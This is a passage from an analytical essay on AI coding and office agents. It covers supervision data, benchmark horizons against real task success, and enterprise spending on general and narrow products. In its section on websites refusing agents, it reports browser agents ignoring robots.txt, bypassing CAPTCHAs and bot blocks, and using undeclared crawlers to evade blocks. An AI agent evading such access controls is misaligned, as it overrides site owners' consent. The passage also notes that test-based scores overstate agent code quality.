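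This history describes how companies sold the products. Claude Code ran on a general model from the start, and an agent that can run any command on a computer can also rename photographs or fill in a spreadsheet. Much of the breadth that Anthropic sold in 2026 was therefore already in the coding product.

Programmers have since begun to run agents in teams. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a scale that begins with one agent doing one task. In the middle, several agents work at once, each in a separate copy of the project so they don't overwrite one another's work. At the top, an orchestrating program continuously assigns tasks from a backlog, and a person steps in only when something fails. On Feng and colleagues' scale, that person has gone from approver to observer.

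### Why code is cheap to check

Suppose an agent changes how a shop calculates late fees. Automated tests run the new code on old invoices with known fees and report within seconds if any result is wrong. Version control, which stores every past version of a program, shows the reviewer which lines changed. The agent works on a separate branch, so no customer sees the changes until someone merges them, and the team can restore the old lines if a fault appears later. The tests and the list of changed lines make the work easier to check, and easy reversal limits the harm from a missed error. The run-length calculations earlier imply that both should lead people to leave agents alone for longer.

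Anthropic gives much the same explanation in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, suggesting that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output can take a lot of effort. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file) that agents made through Anthropic's API, and no other field for more than a few percent. This overstates software's share of agents, because a coding task may take hundreds of calls. Across all fields, only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

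Tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, one misreading of the late-fee policy can end up in both. *SWE-bench*, a benchmark built from real problems in GitHub projects, counts a change as correct if it passes the project's tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. Maintainers reject plenty of human work too, but the finding means that a score based on tests alone can greatly overstate how much of an agent's code a team would accept.

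Version control can restore the old fee formula, but it can't refund customers who paid too much or recall the reminders they were sent. These limits matter more as agents begin to run software as well as write it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that deploying, configuring and monitoring software grew from 14% of Claude Code sessions in October 2025 to 21% in April 2026.

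### How long do programmers let agents work?

Anthropic's February study measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

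Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so typical use did not become more autonomous by this measure. Anthropic notes that an influx of inexperienced users could have hidden an increase among the others. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January. This may be partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

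The longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, but a new model could also produce a smooth rise if programmers switch to it gradually and take a few weeks to try harder tasks.

Experienced users supervise differently from new ones:

| | New users | Experienced users |
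|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action has automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

New users tend to approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in about once every 11 turns. Anthropic thinks experienced users oversee the agent differently, but not clearly less. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the results partly support this interpretation. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

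The comparison is between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence that experience matters. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Autonomy and horizon rose together in this group, which knew the tool unusually well.

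Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so a long job may bring more questions. But people are less likely to oversee the individual steps of a complex job. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

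Anthropic's later study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and measures autonomy by who makes the decisions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it is finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Claude took around ten actions per prompt overall, about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user kept control of the details.

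People who knew the subject delegated more. An expert's prompt led to 12 actions on average, compared with five for a novice's, and the gap appeared in every kind of work. This fits the checking argument, because an expert can describe the task precisely and will notice sooner if the result is wrong. The study excludes sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of use and are presumably the most autonomous.

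By October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents in the background for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, an elevenfold increase, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two-thirds of them had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

Those 5.7 workdays are about 46 hours of agent work. By the author's calculation, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day watching agents would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Supervision per hour of work can therefore fall sharply even if no single agent runs for longer than before. Running time is a poor measure of results, because it includes time agents spend stuck in loops.

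Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that OpenAI's researchers used agents more in every stage of research between January and August, but they too rarely used them for high-level planning. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy a system.

Anthropic's own research seems to have moved faster. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. In one example, Claude found and repaired a fault in a data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer checks the end of the chain, as in Demirer and colleagues' model.

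### Longer tasks on tests than at work

Horizons have grown very fast on tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November results. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Today's best reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

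The numbers are lower for real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finished the research tasks that the company's staff gave them.

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46% includes only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. If agents succeed on slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon on this work is about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

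OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and the success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI.

Agents' success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as good at watching tests but shaky at writing core code. When tasks were twice as long, success fell from 46% to 35%. It would have fallen to 21% if the longer task were equivalent to two independent tasks in a row.

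When success rates decline slowly as tasks get longer, requiring more reliable work shortens the horizon considerably. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses a standard of 80% success instead of 50%. At that level, a projection from benchmark scores put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, which was 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data.

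A success rate of 80% at twelve minutes is compatible with one of 46% at nearly three hours. When success depends mostly on the kind of task, giving an agent shorter tasks does little to make it reliable. A manager would do better to find out which kinds of task the agent handles well and let it work unsupervised on those.

Naam's ratio probably makes the agents look weaker than they are. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on another index to METR's scale, and Naam addresses the objection that some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone. Staff also hand over vague tasks, which a benchmark would exclude. Buyers still have to pay for attempts at those tasks, so the company data are the better guide to demand.

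METR's horizons are also uncertain, but not enough to close the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves nearly 12 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

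Task lengths are least certain for the longest tasks. In its January 2026 task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent growth more impressive than the early growth.

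### What is faster coding worth?

Coding agents save a programmer's time even when the programmer stays involved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomized trial in which participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Some worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and some with the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. A buyer would save about 3.6 hours of skilled work by using the better model, without giving up supervision. The trial used only one task, and its result, running time, is easy to measure.

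Writing code is only part of producing software, so Amdahl's law, which Branwen used to argue against human approval, limits the gain from faster coding. If coding takes 40% of the time needed for a release, agents that wrote the code instantly would make releases only about 67% more frequent.

The other 60% is work such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and deploying them. A software company that has already sped up its coding gains most from agents that can help with those steps. The growth in using Claude Code to operate software is consistent with this. Over the same seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. All of these tasks are within software development, and a narrow agent could do them.

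Users also say they value agents highly. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, and Udinmwen reports use of up to $23,000 a day. The survey question was hypothetical, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Even so, OpenAI uses a great deal of autonomous, long-running labor for one broad kind of work.

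### Why did coding agents spread to office work?

When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, it said developers had quickly begun using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding. Anthropic staff said they had built Cowork in about a week and a half, mostly with Claude Code. OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex in February and similarly presented the agent as one that uses code to get other work done on a computer.

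A week and a half is very little time for a new product line, which strongly suggests that the skills transferred with little extra work. An agent that reads a project, makes a plan, edits files and checks the outcome needs few new abilities to sort a folder of receipts. It can often do office work by programming. For example, it can write a short script to search 300 contracts for missing clauses.

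A vendor that can broaden its agent at so little cost will do so even if most customers value the added breadth only slightly, which is the joint supply described earlier. The release of Cowork is therefore weak evidence that companies wanted one agent for everything.

Use of Claude Code, a product made for programmers, is stronger evidence of demand. Writing and data analysis already made up about 10% of its sessions in October 2025, three months before Cowork came out, and about 20% by April 2026. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and law. These people evidently wanted an agent that would carry out their work, not just a chat assistant that answered questions.

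But a sales manager who wants an autonomous agent for sales and a lawyer who wants one for contracts could each be content with a narrow product. Their combined use makes Claude Code look general, even though neither needs what the other uses it for. Whether breadth and autonomy are complements depends on what a single customer wants, which Anthropic's data can't show. The sample has about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, so it shows how users differ but very little about the range of work any one of them does.

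The ease of adapting coding agents to other work therefore explains the timing of their spread better than demand for breadth does. Buyers paid for autonomy and longer tasks in a coding product for nearly a year before the vendors sold the same agent for other work. The demand for breadth that did appear was for autonomy in more occupations.

People who don't work in software do almost as well with the agent as those who do, at least by Anthropic's measure. Users in software occupations reached "verified success" in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. For sessions that produced code, the rates were 34% and 29%. To count as verified, a session needs a firm sign of success, such as a passed test, a saved change to the code or an explicit confirmation from the user. A report on a competitor's prices has no test to pass, so the measure is least informative about this kind of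 work, which is the newest to these agents.

Models do less well on tests that cover judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Part of the reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when software can automatically check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible, and warns that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. Easy checking has thus made coding agents better and made people more willing to let them work unsupervised.

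Cowork's users get the agent without most of those checks. Some office tasks have a good substitute. If an agent reconciles a month of accounts, a bookkeeper can quickly check that the total matches the bank statement. A folder of edited contracts has no such total to check, and the earlier versions may be lost unless someone saved a copy first.

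## Do buyers choose general assistants or narrow agents?

Businesses spend about twice as much on narrow AI products as on general-purpose assistants, if coding agents count as narrow. If the AI labs' own coding agents count as general, businesses spend more on general products.

### Where the money goes

The most detailed figures come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published in November. Menlo estimates that by September companies were spending at a rate of $176.8 billion a year to use AI, up from $33 billion in 2025. Applications, the finished products that employees and customers use, accounted for $77.3 billion of this, including $34.0 billion for coding and $25.0 billion for chatbots. Most of the remaining $99.5 billion presumably paid for API access to models, as most non-application spending did in 2025.

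Menlo's 2025 report divided applications by intended user. Tully and colleagues counted $8.4 billion for horizontal products, which serve every function, $7.3 billion for departmental products, including $4.0 billion for coding, and $3.5 billion for vertical products. The 2026 report groups its main figures by use, so coding is now a separate category, and the chatbot category looks like the old horizontal one renamed. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that the chatbot category also covers productivity assistants and grew threefold, which matches a rise from $8.4 billion to $25.0 billion. If the two categories are the same, the two years compare as follows.

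| | 2025 | Share | 2026 | Share | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants | $8.4 billion | 44% | $25.0 billion | 32% | 3.0× |
| Coding | $4.0 billion | 21% | $34.0 billion | 44% | 8.5× |
| Other narrow products | $6.8 billion | 35% | $18.3 billion | 24% | 2.7× |

Menlo itself gives coding's growth as 7.7 times, so it has probably raised the 2025 figure to about $4.4 billion. That would mean the other narrow products grew about 2.9 times. Either way, general assistants and narrow products outside coding grew at nearly the same rate, and both lost share only because coding grew much faster.

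Claude Code and Codex brought in about $24 billion, or 70% of the coding total, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. People also use them for office work, so some of that money arguably belongs with general products. Writing and data analysis made up only about a fifth of Claude Code sessions in April. If a fifth of both agents' revenue came from such work, counting it as general would raise the share of general products from 32% to about 39%. Counting the whole $24 billion would raise it to 63%, but that would overstate the share.

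Growth among the smaller categories was uneven, according to figures from the Menlo report in SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026).

| Function | 2026 spending | Growth | Leading vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer success | $2.7 billion | 4.3× | Sierra, Decagon |
| IT | $1.6 billion | 2.3× | ServiceNow (91%) |
| Sales | $1.4 billion | 3.6× | Clay, Monaco |
| Marketing | $1.2 billion | 1.8× | – |
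| HR | $0.9 billion | 2.5× | Workday (68%) |

Menlo argues that buyers spend where agents can act, learn a workflow and verify the results. This fits coding and customer support. It also fits marketing, where spending grew slowest and results are hard to verify because quality is a matter of taste. It fits chatbots less well, since they rely on users to check the answers.

The labs' share of all deployment spending rose from 50% to 69%, but this includes what narrow vendors pay the labs for models, so the rise doesn't by itself show that buyers prefer general products. Menlo estimates spending on other companies' assistants at $9.5 billion, which leaves about $15.5 billion for the labs' own. Adding the labs' coding agents brings their applications to roughly $39.5 billion, about a third of the $122.7 billion they receive. Menlo may count some of the rest twice, once when a customer pays a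 vendor such as Cursor and again when Cursor pays for a model.

### How far to trust the figures

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, Legora and OpenRouter. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models and supplies some of the report's usage data. Menlo marks these investments with asterisks, but it still profits if readers believe that spending is growing fast and flowing to Anthropic.

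Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) notes that the headline figure of $176.8 billion is an annualized rate, not the amount companies had spent by September. The average respondent's spending rose to 4.7 times the previous year's level, but the median respondent's rose to only 2.2 times. A few very heavy users therefore account for much of the growth, and their purchases may differ from a typical company's.

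*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) compares four independent estimates of the market for 2025, which range from Menlo's $37 billion to $1.478 trillion from the research firm Gartner. The estimates differ mostly in scope, because Gartner counts the full price of a phone that has an AI feature. The study's own census of vendors found $21.2 billion of disclosed application revenue as of May 2026, close to Menlo's $19 billion for 2025.

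The two sources disagree about how application revenue is split between startups and established companies. The census attributed $17.5 billion to established public software companies and $3.7 billion to private AI firms, while Tully and colleagues gave startups 63% of the market. The census total for private firms is low because they disclose little, and Menlo's total for established firms is low because it left out AI features added to existing software. But the census supports Menlo's finding that models earn more than applications. It put API revenue at $39.6 billion after removing resales, about 1.9 times its application figure.

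Neither source compares general and narrow products using customers' actual payments. *The AI Application Spending Report*, by Moore, Andrusko and Amble (2025) of a16z, another venture capital firm, comes closer. It uses payments that startups made through the financial company Mercury between June and August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic ranked first and second. Horizontal companies made up 60% of the top 50, but this is a share of companies, not of dollars. The report also counts image generators and app builders as horizontal because people in any role now use them. Many of those products are narrow by the definitions used here.

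Moore and colleagues also looked at how much the role-specific products do on their own. Of 17 companies selling them, 12 offered tools that help employees work faster, and five offered what a vendor would call an AI employee, which completes a workflow from start to finish. So startups that bought narrow products in 2025 mostly bought supervised ones.

Better numbers for the labs should become available now that Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, October 26, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company's huge growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again. A rate that Menlo annualized in September could therefore be too high or too low as a forecast.

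### What general assistants sell

Vendors of general products advertise fairly few uses. They advertised 12 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* for researching and summarizing information, 11 for automating workflows across departments, and seven for operating a browser, for example to fill in forms or make bookings. Large companies that buy general models also tend to choose different labs for different uses. In a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, OpenAI leads in general chatbots, company knowledge search and customer support, while Anthropic leads in software development and data analysis.

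Until recently, companies bought assistants mainly for supervised work. In 2025, copilots such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot earned $7.2 billion of the $8.4 billion spent on horizontal products, while agent platforms such as Salesforce's Agentforce earned $750 million. Many of the systems called agents were simpler than the term implies. Tully and colleagues found that a model planned its actions, observed the results and adapted in only 16% of companies' deployments and 27% of startups'.

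Menlo reports that agents now account for 80% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on OpenRouter. Agent traffic there has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February, while human traffic has grown fivefold. Token counts exaggerate the shift toward agents, because an agent may reread a whole project to change one line. They also don't show how many kinds of work the agents do.

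Revenue is a better guide to what buyers choose. The labs' coding agents now bring in $24 billion, more than the about $15.5 billion from their chat assistants. So the companies best known for general assistants have sold autonomous agents mostly for software development, where the agents' work is easy to check.

Consumers have been slower to let agents make purchases. About four in ten AI users have tried an agent, according to Menlo's 2026 survey of consumers, but that doesn't mean they would let one shop for them. ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites, asks for the user's approval at checkout. The journalist Matt Marshall (2026) reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* that PayPal trained a smaller model for its agent, which helps people research and buy products, and found that accuracy improved, but not enough. Klarna's shopping assistant is still in a small trial.

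A consumer has little reason to give up that approval. Suppose a shopper values her time at $20 an hour. Approving an order takes her 30 seconds, or about 17 cents, and returning a wrong item takes half an hour, or $10. Approval is worthwhile if it prevents a mistake in more than one of every 60 orders. An office that places thousands of similar orders could replace manual approval with an automatic check, but her orders vary too much for that, since she might buy a kettle and then a birthday present. The agent can still save her an hour of comparing kettles, so general shopping assistants could become popular without becoming very autonomous.

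### How much latitude general products get

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* grades autonomy by the user's role, using Feng and colleagues' five-level scale: operator (1), collaborator (2), consultant (3), approver (4) and observer (5).

| Type of product | Usual levels |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 1–3 |
| Browser agents | 4–5 |
| Enterprise agents while a person is setting them up | 1–2 |
| Enterprise agents once deployed | 3–5 |

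Chat assistants score low because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. But a single product can cover most of the scale. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation is at level 1, while its "deep research" mode, which searches and writes a report by itself, reaches levels 3 to 5. The Index warns that users of such a product may not realize when a request will lead to consequential actions.

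An agent can have a high autonomy level without anyone having decided to trust it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, rates 4 to 5 partly because users can't easily step in once it has started. The AI Agent Index found no safety evaluation specific to Comet. Of the 13 products with the most autonomy, only four had published evaluations of their safety as agents, according to the Index's website. A company that must answer for an agent's mistakes would want to see such an evaluation before allowing that much autonomy.

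The Index can't show whether narrow products get more latitude than general ones, because it leaves out agents made for a single field, such as Harvey's. It includes Claude Code only because it can also do general work. The Index also describes products as of December 31, 2025, before the big increase in agent traffic.

The enterprise platforms come closest to a useful comparison. The software company HubSpot sells Breeze, a platform on which a business can set up agents for marketing, sales or support. Each agent gets a template, a set of tools and access to certain records. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically, say when a record changes, can run at level 5. The business buys a broad platform, sets up a narrow agent on it and only then lets the agent work alone. Given liability, one would expect this trade-off between range and autonomy.

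Browser agents are the exception because they handle a wide range of tasks with great autonomy. They also depend on websites whose owners never agreed to give them access.

### When websites refuse an agent

Website owners can keep software out in several ways. A robots.txt file lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to stop software, and other systems block traffic that doesn't look human. Agents often ignore robots.txt and try to get around the other barriers. The maker of Browser Use advertises that its agent can bypass them and browse "like a human". Six of the 30 products in the Index send signals that make them resemble an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish stable details that a website could use to recognize them.

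Perplexity argues that its assistant works like a human assistant when it fetches something for a user, so rules for automated crawlers shouldn't apply. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. The internet company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers to evade blocks.

Retailers have commercial as well as technical reasons to object to shopping agents. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle ignores the advertisements and related products that a shopper would see while browsing. Banks can discourage the use of agents without blocking them. JPMorgan Chase has warned that customers who share their login details with an agent must bear any losses, which makes autonomous payments less attractive even where the technology works.

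When businesses refuse access to agents, this limits general agents more than narrow ones because their tasks involve more businesses. Suppose an agent planning a weekend away has to use an airline, a hotel, a restaurant and a museum, each of which has a 90% chance of admitting it. It can finish the job only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time, and a better model would not raise that figure. An airline's own support agent avoids this problem because it has agreed access to the airline's bookings. A travel company could negotiate access with a few dozen partners, but the maker of a general agent would need agreements with businesses across a large part of the internet.

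Shared standards could make those agreements cheaper. Twenty of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to other software. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that cryptographically signed its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. Such standards would help general agents most, but they also help website owners identify agents, which the owners may then refuse.

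The limit applies much less to general agents inside a company than to those on the open web. An employer can connect one agent to its own email, accounts and customer records without needing anyone outside to agree. PayPal and Klarna are in between. They want to serve shoppers across many stores, but they already have relationships with merchants who accept their payments.

### General models inside narrow products

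Most narrow agents are general models with restrictions. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 17 used closed models, which a developer offers only as a service, and 10 of those 17 named a Claude or GPT model. Fourteen teams used their models without further training, and two said that existing models did everything they needed.

The teams then limited what the model could access or change. One agent that investigates software failures can write reports but can't change the company's systems, which it reads through a layer of software that hides the details. Another has only the permissions of the employee using it. Agents that deal with customers often search only documents the team has chosen.

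A vendor has good reason to use a general model and restrict its actions. An AI insurance agent needs wide knowledge of medicine and language to understand whatever a doctor writes, but it needs only a few actions. Drexler drew the same distinction between what a service knows and what it does. Training a model with just the right knowledge would be expensive, while the cost of a general model is spread over all its users. Blocking or unblocking an action takes only a few lines of code, so the narrowness of these products is weak evidence of how narrow they will remain.

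Some teams still use specialized models. Three of the four interviewed teams with strict time limits had trained their models further, some for voice agents that must reply at conversational speed. Others had too many requests to afford a closed model, or faced rules against sending data outside. Some scientific agents pair a chemistry model with a general one. Upwork uses small trained models for repetitive work, such as matching freelancers to jobs, and large ones for open-ended work, according to Matt Marshall.

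Whether the extra training pays off depends on the volume of requests and how quickly better base models appear. Suppose a vendor handles two million requests a month, at 5 cents each with a general model or 1 cent with a small model it has trained itself. The small model saves $80,000 a month. If it costs $300,000 to train and a better base model makes it obsolete after six months, the vendor gains $180,000. If that happens after three months, the vendor loses $60,000. PayPal decided to do less of this training partly because it had to start again with each new model. Intercom handles enough requests that its own model, Apex, is more likely to pay off.

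Open models, which anyone can download and run, offer vendors another way to save money. Their share of American companies' token use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. 岳 gives an average price of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending, so price alone explains the gap between the two shares. Broad capability is becoming cheap enough that vendors may buy it even where they hardly need it.

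### What it costs to switch models

Vendors of narrow agents are often slow to replace their models, though they should be able to switch whenever a better one comes out. Matt Marshall describes the October survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, in which 47% of respondents said they had replaced the model in a working product during the past year. The respondents worked on AI at companies with at least 100 employees.

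| Result of replacing the model | Share of those who did |
|---|---|
| Took almost no extra effort | 13% |
| Took a few weeks or more of engineering | 70% |
| Took more than a month | 36% |
| Lower performance led to rework, or the company went back to the old model | 45% |

The trouble comes from the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and controls its tools. Engineers adjust the harness to suit one model, and the next model may behave differently. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document storage company Box, said that the harness now affects results more than the choice among leading models. Pan and colleagues met a team that kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade would have broken its agent.

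The work of switching models gives customers a reason to buy from a narrow vendor instead of building their own agents. If 500 law firms each built an agent directly on a general model, each would face weeks of work whenever it wanted to move to a better model. A vendor can do that work once for all 500. The same work makes it harder for the vendor to leave a lab that raises its prices or starts to compete with it.

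Spending can still shift quickly between providers. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. New projects may explain much of this shift, since they have no old harness to adjust.

### Labs as suppliers and competitors

Coding shows how quickly an AI lab can start competing with its customers. In 2025 Cursor was using AI labs' models to win programmers from GitHub Copilot. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI took 70% of coding revenue with their own agents, up from a little over 20%.

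A lab has a cost advantage when it competes with a company that buys its models. Suppose a programmer's monthly use costs a lab $60 in computing, and the lab charges vendors $150 for the same usage. The lab can sell its own agent for $100 and make $40, while a vendor that matches the price loses $50. The vendor could use a cheaper open model or charge more for a better product, but it can't run the lab's model at the lab's cost. The lab can also train its model to work with its harness.

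In other fields the labs face stronger incumbents. ServiceNow has 91% of AI spending in IT, and Workday has 68% in HR. Databricks and Snowflake, which store companies' data, together have 88% in data science. Menlo found little evidence that businesses are replacing systems like these with AI. ServiceNow and Workday are succeeding because they already hold the records an agent needs, not because buyers prefer narrow AI.

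### Will narrow products last?

The best argument that buyers won't choose narrow agents begins with coding, the largest narrow market, most of which the labs took in one year. They could repeat this wherever an independent product consists mainly of a model and a harness. Each new model can also erase what a vendor gained by training an older one. Moore and colleagues found that tools once meant for designers or engineers had spread through whole companies, which makes a single product for everyone more attractive.

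The best argument for narrow agents also starts with coding, where independent vendors' revenue grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion, even as the labs were taking the lead. Outside coding, narrow products have kept pace with general assistants despite enormous improvements in the general models. Many have something a lab can't reproduce by training a better model, such as agreed access to a customer's records or enough experience of one task to guarantee the result. The median large company also doesn't fully trust any one vendor, so it runs three platforms for coordinating agents, according to Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*. Such a company is unlikely to hand all its work to one general agent soon.

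Coding is probably a poor guide to the other markets. A coding agent can test its own work and needs no outside permission, and a programmer can try a rival product in an afternoon, while an HR department can't move its payroll records so easily. Independent coding vendors' share of the market fell from nearly 80% to about 30%, so they grew only because the whole market was growing so fast, and they will have a harder time when it slows. The safest narrow vendors are those that hold the records, control access or take responsibility for the result. The most exposed are those that mostly pass a customer's request to someone else's model.

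The year after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 gives some evidence for both Bostrom's and Drexler's views of special-purpose software. Outside coding, spending on narrow products nearly tripled as general models improved, which Drexler would predict. In coding, much of the new money went to the companies that make the models, but buyers spent it on coding agents.
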